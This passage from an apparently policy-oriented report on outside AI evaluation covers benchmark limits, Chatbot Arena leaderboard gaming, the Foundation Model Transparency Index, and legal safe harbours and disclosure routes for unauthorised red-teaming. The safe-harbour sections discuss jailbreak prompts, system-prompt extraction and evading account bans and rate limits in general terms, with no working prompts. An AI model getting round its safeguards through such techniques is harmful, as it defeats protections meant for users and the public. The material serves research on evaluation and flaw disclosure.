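An evaluator can instead keep the questions secret, as some evaluators discussed in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) do. Readers then have to trust whoever holds the questions, and the dispute over OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath showed that this trust is fragile. Continually writing new questions avoids both problems but requires ongoing funding.

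Even a clean test becomes saturated once every leading model gets nearly everything right, and it then no longer separates them. In HELM's first edition the best model solved 52.1 per cent of a set of school-level maths problems. By 2025 Xu and colleagues were using olympiad-level problems, and they chose scenarios partly by whether the best models had already saturated them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates that leading benchmarks often stay useful for less than two years. Language models drafted the report and people checked it, but the estimate fits HELM's own history.

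The model can change as well. A customer who sends questions to a name such as "GPT-5" cannot see which version is answering. Liang and colleagues recorded the time of every query and had to assume that no model changed while they were testing it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap a model's weights without notice. Resellers may also offer a compressed version, which stores the weights less precisely, under the same name. A score may therefore fall because the model is different, and last year's score may belong to a model that nobody can test any more. To check whether a developer has fixed a flaw, an assessor needs to know which version answered.

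Agent tests have made public benchmarking much more expensive to keep up. Running nine models on nine agent benchmarks cost $40,000, roughly what HELM's first edition would have spent on all its paid models, though HELM also needed a lot of computing for the open ones. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on a single web benchmark would cost about $20,000, so they left it out and ran a cheaper model from the same company. OpenAI gave them credits to test its models. Unless somebody covers the cost, public leaderboards will tend to omit the most expensive models, which often matter most for safety.

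HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers maintain the code as best they can, and the leaderboards remain online, but nobody will add new evaluations to them. Two days later a notice appeared about a bug in the first version of Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), which shows that even finished results need someone to correct them. Adan and colleagues' requirement that an evaluator's institution last is evidently hard to meet even at one of the world's richest universities.

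### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses questions from the public instead of a fixed set. It began in 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group that started at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two models, which the site picks and labels only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, a model's reputation cannot influence the vote.

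The Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sport. It gives each competitor a strength, and the chance that one beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in three votes out of four. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes after several months and found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters. But the score measures which answers people prefer, and those answers can be wrong or unsafe.

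Developers soon wanted to top the Arena's rankings. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and the Arena listed one called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and it differed from the one people could download. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to add the downloadable version and tightened their rules.

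Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They studied about two million contests between 243 models and found that the Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

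Testing many versions raises the published score even if none of them is better than the others. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it falls somewhat above or below the model's true strength, and a developer who picks the highest of several scores is selecting partly for luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error overlap, as expected for identical models, but the leaderboard would have shown them at different ranks. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

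Developers also gain data from the Arena, because those who run their own models receive every question that visitors put to them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7 per cent between them. Part of the reason is that the site showed some companies' models far more often. The researchers tested how much such data help by training a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a test built from Arena questions from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model gained little on other tasks. This supports a worry in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that models become too closely fitted to the formats and topics popular on the site.

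Singh and colleagues had a stake in the matter because several of them worked at Cohere, whose models were on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed one of those models. Kapoor, of the Princeton leaderboard, was also an author. The estimates of how much data each developer received rest on the study's methods, but the experiment with the identical copies does not depend on who ran it. The researchers asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions per developer, perhaps at three.

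The operators publicly disputed the study, arguing that any developer could submit more models, so one that submitted fewer was not treated unfairly. This partly answers the charge of favouritism, though a small laboratory may not have known that it could ask, or may not have had dozens of versions to enter. It doesn't answer the statistical objection, because if every developer published only its luckiest score, all the scores would be too high.

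In 2025, the Arena's founders turned the project into a company with outside investors. A company that runs a leaderboard needs developers' models to attract visitors, and it may also want those developers as customers.

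## Scoring developers on what they disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers can also assess a developer without running its models, by checking what it tells the public about them. This takes no credits and can cover matters that no prompt will reveal, such as where the training data came from or how much the people who labelled it earned. A group at Stanford's CRFM, the centre that built HELM, has done this with researchers from MIT and Princeton since October 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index covers some fairly small models as well as frontier ones, because a foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses.

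### How a company earns a point

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators, and a company gets one point for each it meets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) groups them by stage of a model's life. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, including data, labour, computing and energy. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what uses the company forbids and how it reports incidents.

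The team asks each company for a report on its flagship model that addresses every indicator. In 2025 companies had four weeks to write one, with up to two more on request, and seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, using only what the companies had published. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude ran a parallel search, and people checked its findings. On average it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found on eight.

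Two team members then scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Awarding points at random at the same rate would have produced agreement on somewhat more than half. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to give a first response, which often led to emails and meetings. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points at this stage, nearly a quarter of the final average. A company with staff to spare for the correspondence may therefore score higher than an equally open one without them, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort affects the scores considerably.

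One indicator concerns credits that let outsiders study a model for free. To earn the point, a company must publish where to apply, how it selects applicants and how soon it will give them a decision. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI's submission for its o3 model described a programme that gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, and reviews applications every three months. OpenAI also described a fund that gives open-source projects up to $25,000 in credits. The scorers awarded no point because OpenAI had not disclosed its selection criteria or its policy on timing. Under the same rule, a company that declares that it gives outsiders no credits earns the point, although OpenAI's programme would be more useful to a university laboratory.

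Companies can earn other points in the same way. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM gained three points on data made by human workers by stating that it had acquired no new data of this kind. It gained another on payments for licensed data, although it said a contract prevented it from disclosing what it paid one supplier. It earned the point for giving a third party access to its training data by citing Schellman, a firm that audited it for a certificate in AI management. These answers give the public some information, but they don't give academics any access.

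### Three editions and three averages

| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the evidence came from | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team's search of public information | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven reports by companies, six by the team | New set, with nine unchanged |

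The three editions of the index did not measure the same thing, so it is not quite right to conclude from the average scores that developers became much more open in 2024, or that they then went almost all the way back. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the latest result as a fall in the average from 58 to 40, but notes that the criteria had changed.

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method. In the first edition, companies could score only for information they had already published. In the second, they could also put new information in their reports, which the team then made public, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of these disclosures were substantial, such as how much computing had gone into a model. Others were minor, such as several companies' clarification that they had used no human labour to make training data. *The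 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that greater transparency is feasible, which seems fair. But the team asked 19 developers for reports and scored only the 14 that supplied them, so the average score of 58 covers only companies that chose to take part.

By 2025 far fewer developers were willing to write a report. Only seven of the 23 that the team approached did so, and they averaged 54, not far below the previous year's average of 58. The team wrote the reports for six other companies itself, and those companies averaged 25. Four of the six (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index and averaged 21.5. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their published changes work out to an average fall of only five or six points, a third of the fall in the overall average. Seven of the nine companies' scores fell, while IBM rose from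 64 to 95 and Writer, a smaller AI firm, rose from 56 to 72.

Even that smaller fall is between scores based on different criteria. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new indicators and reworked 36 others. Some changes made the criteria stricter. A company could previously earn a point by publicly stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. A company only has to name its five largest sources of each kind of data, and if it lacks a figure because a supplier holds it, it can usually earn the point by explaining this and naming the supplier.

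Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is hard to attribute to changes in method. Google and Amazon also wrote their own reports in both years and faced the same new indicators, but they lost only six and two points. Meta scored lower on every stage of the model's life. It had published a technical report for Llama 2 that set out the kinds of harmful content it had considered, but it published none for Llama 4. The French company Mistral fell further, from 55 to 18, but more had changed. Its 2024 report covered a model with downloadable weights, while its 2025 flagship was a closed model and Mistral did not write that year's report. It lost all 15 of its points on what goes into a model.

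The best evidence of a decline is that some companies withheld facts they had disclosed the year before, which a change in scoring cannot explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

### What the 2025 scores show

The table gives each company's total score and two other scores based on the same results. The first averages the company's percentages on the 15 largest topics, so each of those topics counts equally no matter how many indicators it has. The second counts only the ten indicators on a model's risks and the safeguards the developer trained into it.

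| Company | Who wrote the report | Total score | Average over 15 topics (%) | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | 95 | 93 | 9 |
| Writer | Company | 72 | 69 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 66 | 64 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Index team | 46 | 52 | 7 |
| Google | Company | 41 | 40 | 3 |
| Amazon | Company | 39 | 42 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Company | 35 | 38 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Index team | 32 | 33 | 2 |
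| Meta | Company | 31 | 37 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Index team | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| Mistral | Index team | 18 | 20 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Index team | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| xAI | Index team | 14 | 17 | 0 |

Giving every indicator equal weight is a debatable choice, because a company gets as much credit for reporting how much water it used in training as for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results. If every topic counted equally instead, Amazon would pass Google and Meta would pass DeepSeek, but no company would move far in the overall ranking. The weighting matters much more to a reader who mainly wants to know about safety. On risks and safeguards, OpenAI ties with Anthropic for second place and is well ahead of Writer, whose total score is twice OpenAI's. For a reader interested in safety, the topic scores, which Wan and colleagues publish, are more useful than the total.

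Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so anyone who runs a public benchmark still has to guess at contamination. Companies scored worst on disclosing the size, make-up and availability of their training data, at 15 per cent on average. Ten disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training.

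Wan and colleagues claim to measure only transparency, which they value as a means to other ends, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe. A developer that tests its model for risks and publishes alarming figures earns the same point as one that publishes reassuring figures. The scorers also accept a company's statements without inspecting its records. A low score is not evidence of danger, though it means that outsiders have little information for judging the model. Wan and colleagues also warn against confusing transparency with openness, meaning the release of a model's weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their flagship models but finished in the lower half.

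The models that worry people most did not earn the best scores. IBM said its Granite 3 model with eight billion parameters cost about $10 million to build, and Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing. IBM earned every point on what goes into a model, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that current conditions do not prevent disclosure. But IBM had less to lose than a company whose lead depends on how it trains a far more expensive model. Google argued that computing figures, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same sentence about protecting proprietary information. Both companies still disclosed some security information, describing how they protect their weights from theft.

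### Disclosing for the sake of points

IBM has a commercial reason to score well. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises its score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the next company, and an IBM researcher describes openness as part of the pitch to customers. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what is in a model before they build on it. Almost all of IBM's answers also copy the format of the sample answers the index team sent with the indicators.

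This would be a serious flaw if the index were only a measurement, but it is also meant to change what companies do. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) already listed encouraging developers to share more as an aim, and Wan and colleagues describe the index as a way of shaping companies as well as studying them. Academics can use IBM's figure for training data whatever the company's motive for publishing it. Answers are harmful when they fit the wording of an indicator but give the reader almost no information, as "text generation" did. To prevent such answers, the team has to keep tightening the criteria, and each change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

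Some evidence suggests that the index changed what companies do. Every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 published new information for the second edition, and some set up internal procedures to prepare their reports. Wan and colleagues also credit the 2025 edition with new disclosures about protecting model weights. The index had less influence on the largest developers. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored between 31 and 46, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but see little reason to aim for the top.

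Companies can also refuse to take part. One that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Microsoft, which had submitted a report in 2024, declined and got no score, while xAI submitted nothing but was still scored, and came joint last.

The index also has ties to some of the companies it ranks. Stanford CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and state that the partnerships did not affect the results and that the scores were final before Klyman moved. Readers can check the reasoning behind IBM's score of 95 because Stanford publishes every answer with its score and the reason for it. Wan and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

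Wan and colleagues write that the first edition of the index influenced the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. This is the team's own account of its influence. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of the 13 experts who wrote the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the EU act. The act has influenced the index too. The team aligned its 2025 indicators on data with the EU's template for the summary of training data that the act requires developers to publish. Wan and colleagues expect that requirement to raise scores from 2026 onwards, which will make it hard to tell how much of any rise is due to the index. In late July 2026, the index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed no newer edition.

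## Legal risk and safe harbours for researchers who test without permission

A developer's disclosures cannot establish whether its safeguards work, so someone has to try to get past them by asking the model for things the developer forbids. The rules against this rarely make a clear exception for academics.

### One study, from first prompt to publication

Suppose a doctoral student at an American university wants to know whether a commercial chatbot will write malware if asked to during a role-play. She has no agreement with the developer and uses her laboratory's paid account.

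A researcher who tests a model without permission risks breaching the terms of service attached to the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a customer who violates the usage policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses, also violates these terms. The researcher's first jailbreak prompt therefore probably breaches the contract even if it fails, and the developer may close the account or take legal action. Some studies carry the more serious risk of prosecution, because in certain jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly get a model to generate some kinds of content, particularly images and video, even for research.

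Next she writes a program that sends thousands of variations of the prompt, which the developer's systems may detect. Suspending her account would stop her study and every other project that uses it. Masterkey, a jailbreak study of several chatbots, left the Chinese company Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiments partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

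A banned researcher could carry on under a new account, as the artist Reid Southen did. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, banned him after he reported early results from a study of how its model reproduces copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

Two US statutes may expose researchers to legal risk when they test a model without permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could invoke it against researchers who use a model in unintended ways, though they say its application to attacks on AI models is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted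 work, and a developer might claim that a jailbreak does this to its software. Both statutes carry criminal penalties in some cases.

The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover a student testing an AI model. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen said the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Cohen is chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders to report flaws. A study of racial bias has a weaker claim to be security research than a study of malware.

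If the role-play works, the student has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the prompt at once could help criminals, but publishing only a summary would prevent other researchers from repeating her test. Publishing would also reveal to the developer that she broke its rules. If she reports the finding to the developer first, she may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Longpre and colleagues found no shared norms on when to notify a company or how much to release, and they say some researchers show sensitive findings only to close contacts.

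### What developers' rules said in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered full legal protection for research into how a model behaves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta protected people who looked for conventional security flaws, such as a way into other users' accounts, but Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper, though what that included remained unclear. Cohere allowed deliberate stress-testing if the tester reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

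Every company's rules on suspension also had gaps. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave much detail about how they enforced their policies, and only Google and Inflection gave users some explanation when they blocked a request. The team found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot check how many cases there were or what the researchers had done. They cited no lawsuit by an AI developer against an academic.

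Fear may still change what people study. The team reports from informal discussions with colleagues that some researchers choose milder attacks, or test text when images would be more revealing. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers can download them and then have no account to lose. But these discussions included only people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they cannot show how much research the rules have prevented.

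Longpre and colleagues worried that AI companies would follow social media platforms, which had used their terms of service against critics, as when Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University's Ad Observatory in 2021. AI developers have more control than those platforms, because most chatbots require an account and their answers aren't public. An open letter backed Longpre and colleagues' proposals. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, told the Copyright Office that the large number of signatories showed a high likelihood of a chilling effect. The letter is good evidence that researchers are concerned, but it gives little indication of how often fear has stopped a study.

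### Protection from lawsuits and from suspension

The paper asks companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under the computer-misuse act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any term of service that forbids the research. If somebody else sued, it would say that the researcher had acted in good faith. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith, so that a researcher it sued anyway could defend her conduct in court. A company cannot waive criminal law, so Longpre and colleagues ask governments for guidance on studies that risk producing illegal content.

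A company that promises not to sue a researcher could still suspend their account. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts that researchers use in good faith. It may not restrict a study because the findings could hurt its business, and it must offer an appeal and restore accounts it has wrongly suspended. For most academics, this protection would probably matter more day to day than a promise not to sue, since suspensions have been documented, while lawsuits are so far mainly a fear.

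In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company's policy covers;
- report vulnerabilities promptly;
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if releasing them would break the law;
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users;
- leave other people's data alone and, if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it and delete every copy.

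The student would therefore have to report her role-play prompt and wait about three months before publishing it, but she could publish it even if the developer disliked the result.

Developers may fear that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal safe harbour depends on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used malware produced during a test, or kept a jailbreak secret in order to sell it, would have broken the conditions, and the company could sue as before. The company could also continue to block harmful requests, because it would have promised only not to sue.

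This reply works less well for the technical safe harbour, because the company has to decide whether to suspend an account while it is in use, before anyone can judge the user's conduct as a whole. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers register a study in advance, giving their institution, account key, topics and timetable. When the company's systems flag an account, staff would check the register. They could suspend an account that isn't on it. If a registered study still worried them, they could suspend its account and explain why to the researcher's supervisor. Ideally, an independent reviewer would hear appeals, perhaps within 30 days. Alternatively, universities and non-profits could approve their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

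Registration would deter most impostors, but not a malicious person with a genuine university post, and an investigation afterwards cannot retrieve a weapon recipe that somebody has already copied. Registration also makes testing less independent, because a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers, and what they are looking for, could treat those accounts differently. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between allowing wider testing and preventing misuse needs more empirical study.

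### The petition for a copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from section 1201. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias and share their methods (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included Klyman supported a wider version covering research into whether AI systems are trustworthy.

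The Register recommended refusing the petition in October 2024, and the Librarian did so. The Register called the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but concluded that section 1201 was not what stood in its way. She went through the techniques the researchers had described:

- **New accounts.** A researcher who opens another account after a ban logs in with a valid password. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention. Hacking the login system would be a different matter.
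- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user may send in a given time. A program that waits longer between requests is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** A safeguard does not lock the software in the way the statute requires, since an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts get through. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other.

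The Register of Copyrights thought the real obstacle was that companies control closed platforms and can exclude whomever they like. In support, she quoted the paper by Longpre and colleagues on the point that legal safe harbours do not prevent account suspensions. She also found no example of a study that fear of section 1201 had stopped, and pointed to several published jailbreak studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard that reported no trouble. Published studies are a poor guide to how many others never reached publication, but the petitioners had the burden of proof.

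She thought an exemption might even have done harm by implying that research outside it was illegal. She also had reservations about letting people experiment on servers they have no right to use. Besides the risk of abuse, heavy testing costs the company money, which might make it harder to offer free or cheap services.

NTIA, the government agency that the Register must consult, favoured an exemption. It agreed with her that section 1201 does not cover new accounts and rate limits, but thought it could cover some jailbreaks. Its example was a prompt that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer has trained it not to disclose.

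The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Register's conclusion that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. On this reading, neither the student's role-play prompt nor her second account would break that law. But the Register cautioned that most of her conclusions rested on a thin record, and a court could disagree. She also stressed that she was not approving the conduct, which may still breach a contract or the computer-misuse act.

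The U.S. Copyright Office is again reviewing requests for exemptions from Section 1201, as it does every three years. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, it sorted the new requests into ten classes on 28 October 2026 and set 7 December as the deadline for supporters' evidence.

### A common route for reporting flaws

In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by more than 30 researchers led by Longpre, proposed a system for reporting and handling AI flaws. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Longpre as calling the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West". Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises the proposal's three parts. Researchers would follow a checklist for good-faith testing and fill in a standard report. Developers would protect those who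 followed the rules and pay bounties for flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone it affected.

The standard form borrows from software security. It is meant to help a developer reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*. The coordination centre would help the student if her role-play prompt also worked on three rival chatbots. At present she would have to find the right person at each company, and any company she missed would still be vulnerable when she published.

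In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a system for reporting AI flaws (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It followed trials with hundreds of red-teamers at the hacker conference DEF CON. FLARE-AI sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

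### What developers allowed in 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the routes open to outsiders in August 2026. Both test models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, so they have an interest in better terms for outside testers. They found that among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

| Programme | Who may take part | Who decides | What researchers may publish |
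|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction | Applicants it accepts, who must sign a confidentiality agreement | OpenAI, by criteria it does not publish | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's bounty for the same risks | Applicants it accepts, who must sign a confidentiality agreement | Anthropic, by criteria it does not publish | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
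| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, without a confidentiality agreement or payment | Anthropic | Their findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

A doctoral student who found a jailbreak under either bounty could not put it in her thesis unless the company agreed. The agreements also do not clearly allow her to warn other developers whose models are vulnerable to the same prompt. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a prompt that extracts instructions for a chemical weapon is dangerous until the company fixes the problem, and parts of the model's answer may stay dangerous permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Their proposal would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies.

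Anthropic's cyber channel shows that a developer can offer much better terms. The company created it after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities within days of launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the terms are much freer for cyber jailbreaks than for weapons jailbreaks. That is plausible, though instructions for a biological weapon are also harder to make harmless with a software update.

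Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products, which give users no place to explain how a jailbreak works. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

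Developers also run access programmes for researchers, which mainly offer credits or paid work. OpenAI reviews applications for the research credits that the transparency index asked about. According to CyberScoop, it also chooses the members of its red-teaming network, commissions their projects and decides who works on each. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that such programmes often failed to tell applicants about rejections, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help. An academic who wants to choose her own question may therefore have to use an ordinary account.

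The closest thing the industry has to a shared legal safe harbour is the one HackerOne launched in January 2026, though the EU's code of practice for AI developers also has non-retaliation terms. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that companies adopting HackerOne's version promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, relax restrictive terms of service and support researchers whom others sue. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a bank adopted it for a chatbot built on another company's model, a researcher who tested the chatbot would have the bank's protection but not necessarily the model developer's.

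## What research partnerships with social media platforms showed

HackerOne's safe harbour is less than a year old, so it is too early to know how AI developers will behave once outside research starts to embarrass them. Social media companies have faced embarrassing outside research for about a decade. They have shared data with academics, run experiments with them, shut out a team that worked without permission, and closed tools that many other researchers relied on. Most of the evidence concerns Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.

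### Social Science One

In 2018 Facebook was in trouble because an academic had collected its users' data through an app and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, in breach of his agreement with Facebook. Facebook asked Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, to review its data privately and help prevent a repeat. King refused. He later told The Harvard Crimson that the arrangement could not work "because I'm an independent academic". Instead, he and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One.

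King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe the problem as a standoff. A company will show a consultant everything, provided that the consultant signs a confidentiality agreement and lets the company approve any publication. Outside academics can publish freely, but the company won't show them much. King and Persily's solution was to give full access to one group of academics and freedom to publish to another:

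1. Facebook agreed to a general topic, the effect of social media on democracy and elections. Together with the project's funders, it also chose the two co-chairs.
2. Senior academics on a commission signed confidentiality agreements, found out what data Facebook held, and gave up the right to publish from it without approval.
3. The commission chose questions that the data could answer and invited proposals from other academics.
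4. After peer review, the commission picked the winners. It could turn down a proposal that touched on a pending lawsuit or a trade secret, which the applicant might know nothing about.
5. The winners received a grant and the data, and could publish without Facebook's approval.

Eight charitable foundations pooled the grant money, so none of it came from Facebook. If Facebook withheld information it had promised, the commission had to say so in public.

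Facebook still set the outer limits of the research. It described the focus as "entirely prospective", meaning upcoming elections, although the argument at the time was about foreign influence on the 2016 US election. King and Persily defend such limits by arguing that few companies would help with research designed solely to judge their own conduct, unless they could also learn how to improve their products. A safety test of an AI model is close to that kind of research, though a developer does benefit from hearing about a flaw before its customers find it.

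The project opened in July 2018, as Campus Technology's *Independent Research Commission Makes Facebook Data Available for Academic Study* (2018) reported, but researchers waited almost two years for the main dataset, which came out in February 2020. King and Persily announced that it covered 38 million web addresses shared publicly on Facebook, with figures on what sorts of people had viewed, shared or liked each one.

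Privacy was a large part of the delay. Facebook altered the figures with a technique called differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count so that nobody can work out from a total whether a particular person clicked on a link. The noise hardly matters for a link that a million people saw, but it can drown the figures for a rarely seen one. After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook had good reason to be careful with academics. But it gave less restricted data to private companies free of charge, according to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, which suggests that privacy was not its only concern. (Bak-Coleman is also the critic of the AI evaluators' conflict-of-interest checklist.)

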